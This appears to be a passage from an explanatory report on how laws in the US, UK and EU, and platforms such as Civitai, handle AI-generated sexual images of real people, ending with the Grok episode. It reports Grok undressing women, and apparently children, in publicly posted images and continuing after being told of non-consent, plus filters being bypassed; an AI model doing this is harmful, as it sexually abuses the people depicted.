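| People who share images | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No publishing intimate images of identifiable people without consent, including realistic fakes | May 2025 |
| People who make images | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No creating or requesting intimate fakes of adults without consent | February 2026 |
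| Hosts | UK Online Safety Act | Effective age checks to keep children away from pornography | July 2025 |
| Hosts | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of a reported intimate image within 48 hours | May 2026 |
| Toolmakers and suppliers | EU AI Act, as amended | No "nudification" apps | December 2026 |

The man in the earlier example, who trains an adapter on photographs of a former colleague and makes sexual pictures of her, doesn't break the TAKE IT DOWN Act if he keeps them to himself. The act punishes publishing such pictures or threatening to. If he posts them, he faces up to two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. The act covers a fake only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture, so it doesn't cover an obvious cartoon of her. In Britain, making the picture is now a crime even if nobody else sees it.

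The British offence also covers asking someone else to make the picture, but most bounties on Civitai asked for a LoRA rather than a picture. If a man pays for a LoRA of his colleague, the file can be used to generate images of her clothed or naked, so a prosecutor would have to show that he was really asking for an intimate image.

#### Hosts

The American removal rule has a similar gap. It lets the woman have an intimate picture and known identical copies taken down. If the man uploads only the adapter, with a sample picture of her in a winter coat, the page contains no intimate picture to report. She also has to find the page first, which is almost impossible for anybody who doesn't know about the archivists' index, because they call such files "LORA".

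The UK's Online Safety Act requires many online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and since 25 July 2025 it has required sites with pornography to check visitors' ages. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Civitai responded by blocking visitors from the UK. British hobbyists then had to disguise their location to download even harmless models from the site, and some complained that the law treated model weights like pornography.

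The block removed Civitai's British audience and presumably most of its legal risk. It did much less to protect British women, because men in other countries could still use the site to make pictures of them.

#### Toolmakers

For tools with one obvious purpose, legislators have begun to reject the face-swapping developers' argument that a tool is neutral and the user is to blame. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition was broad enough to include a file of weights, so the maker of a specialised adapter could be guilty before anyone generated an image with it.

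The European Union's ban on nudification apps covers a wider range of tools. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and also applies to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Releasing a tool for free is no defence in itself, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover practices the act prohibits.

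The ban fits undressing apps much better than it fits the way hobbyists work. The AI Act regulates "systems" and treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as an interface. One person may publish an adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness, another a checkpoint that is good at nudity, and a third a general-purpose interface. None of them has supplied a nudification app, although a user who downloads all three has one. Courts may still hold some of these people responsible, but the ban is too new for anyone to know.

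#### The developers of base models

None of these criminal offences is aimed at a company that publishes a general-purpose base model, even one that people predictably adapt for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues think such companies deserve more of the blame. In October 2025 they counted search results for ten popular families of open video models. Wan 2.x, from Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the results for NSFW models on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of the results for other models. Search results don't measure use, and most NSFW models needn't involve a real person. Still, the concentration means a few developers' choices affect most of what the community builds on.

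They argue that a developer who trains a realistic video model without filtering out pornography, adds weak safeguards and then publishes the weights contributes to foreseeable harm. They accept that determined people can undo safeguards, but think the extra effort deters many others. Civitai's ban gives this some support, since even people in a channel devoted to abusive pictures complained about losing easy access.

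A developer can also change its terms after releasing a model. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit material. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that Civitai therefore removed Stability's core models from its on-site generator, which frustrated users. Civitai complied because it had a business to protect, but someone with a three-year-old copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer could keep using it as before without knowing the terms had changed.

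### When the company ran the model itself

This may suggest that publishing weights causes the trouble, and that a company running its own model would prevent it. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 supports that view. Researchers got some nudity past its filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a counterexample. xAI ran Grok on its own servers and also owned X, the social network where people used it. Around the end of December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok generated the edited images and posted them publicly, often under the original picture.

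The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and didn't establish how many of the people had consented or whether the original photographs were already revealing. Even if only a tenth of the images were abusive, Grok would have made more than 27,000 abusive images a day.

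Central control made abuse easier in Grok's case because the company had put the tool, the victims' photographs and an audience in the same place, with too few safeguards. Users typed a sentence under a woman's picture that was already in front of them. They didn't need a gaming graphics card, 20 photographs of her or any knowledge of LoRAs.

Central control also made it possible to correct Grok. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, but abusers could still use it if they paid. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and Ofcom opened an investigation of X on the 12th. On the 14th, the company announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user. The fix was incomplete, since Reuters journalists were still getting sexualised pictures from the chatbot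 weeks later, even after telling it that the person shown hadn't agreed.

A restriction on every user of X came about two weeks after the surge. Civitai took far longer, banning likeness models in May 2025 although 404 Media had been reporting on them since 2023. It then quickly removed tens of thousands of models. Hugging Face left some of the copies up for nearly five months, and nobody can correct an adapter that someone has already downloaded.

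In the first three cases, most of the delay was the time the company took to decide to act. xAI could have added the restriction before launching the feature, and Civitai could have banned likeness models when it wrote its rules in 2023. Both companies eventually acted for reasons that came from outside.

It came sooner for xAI partly because Grok's pictures were public, so the women, journalists, regulators and anyone else with an account could see what people had done to the women's photographs. Campaign groups can't count the same kind of pictures when people make them at home, so the comparison probably makes the hobbyists' tools look less harmful than they are. In both cases, no update can remove the pictures that people have already saved.
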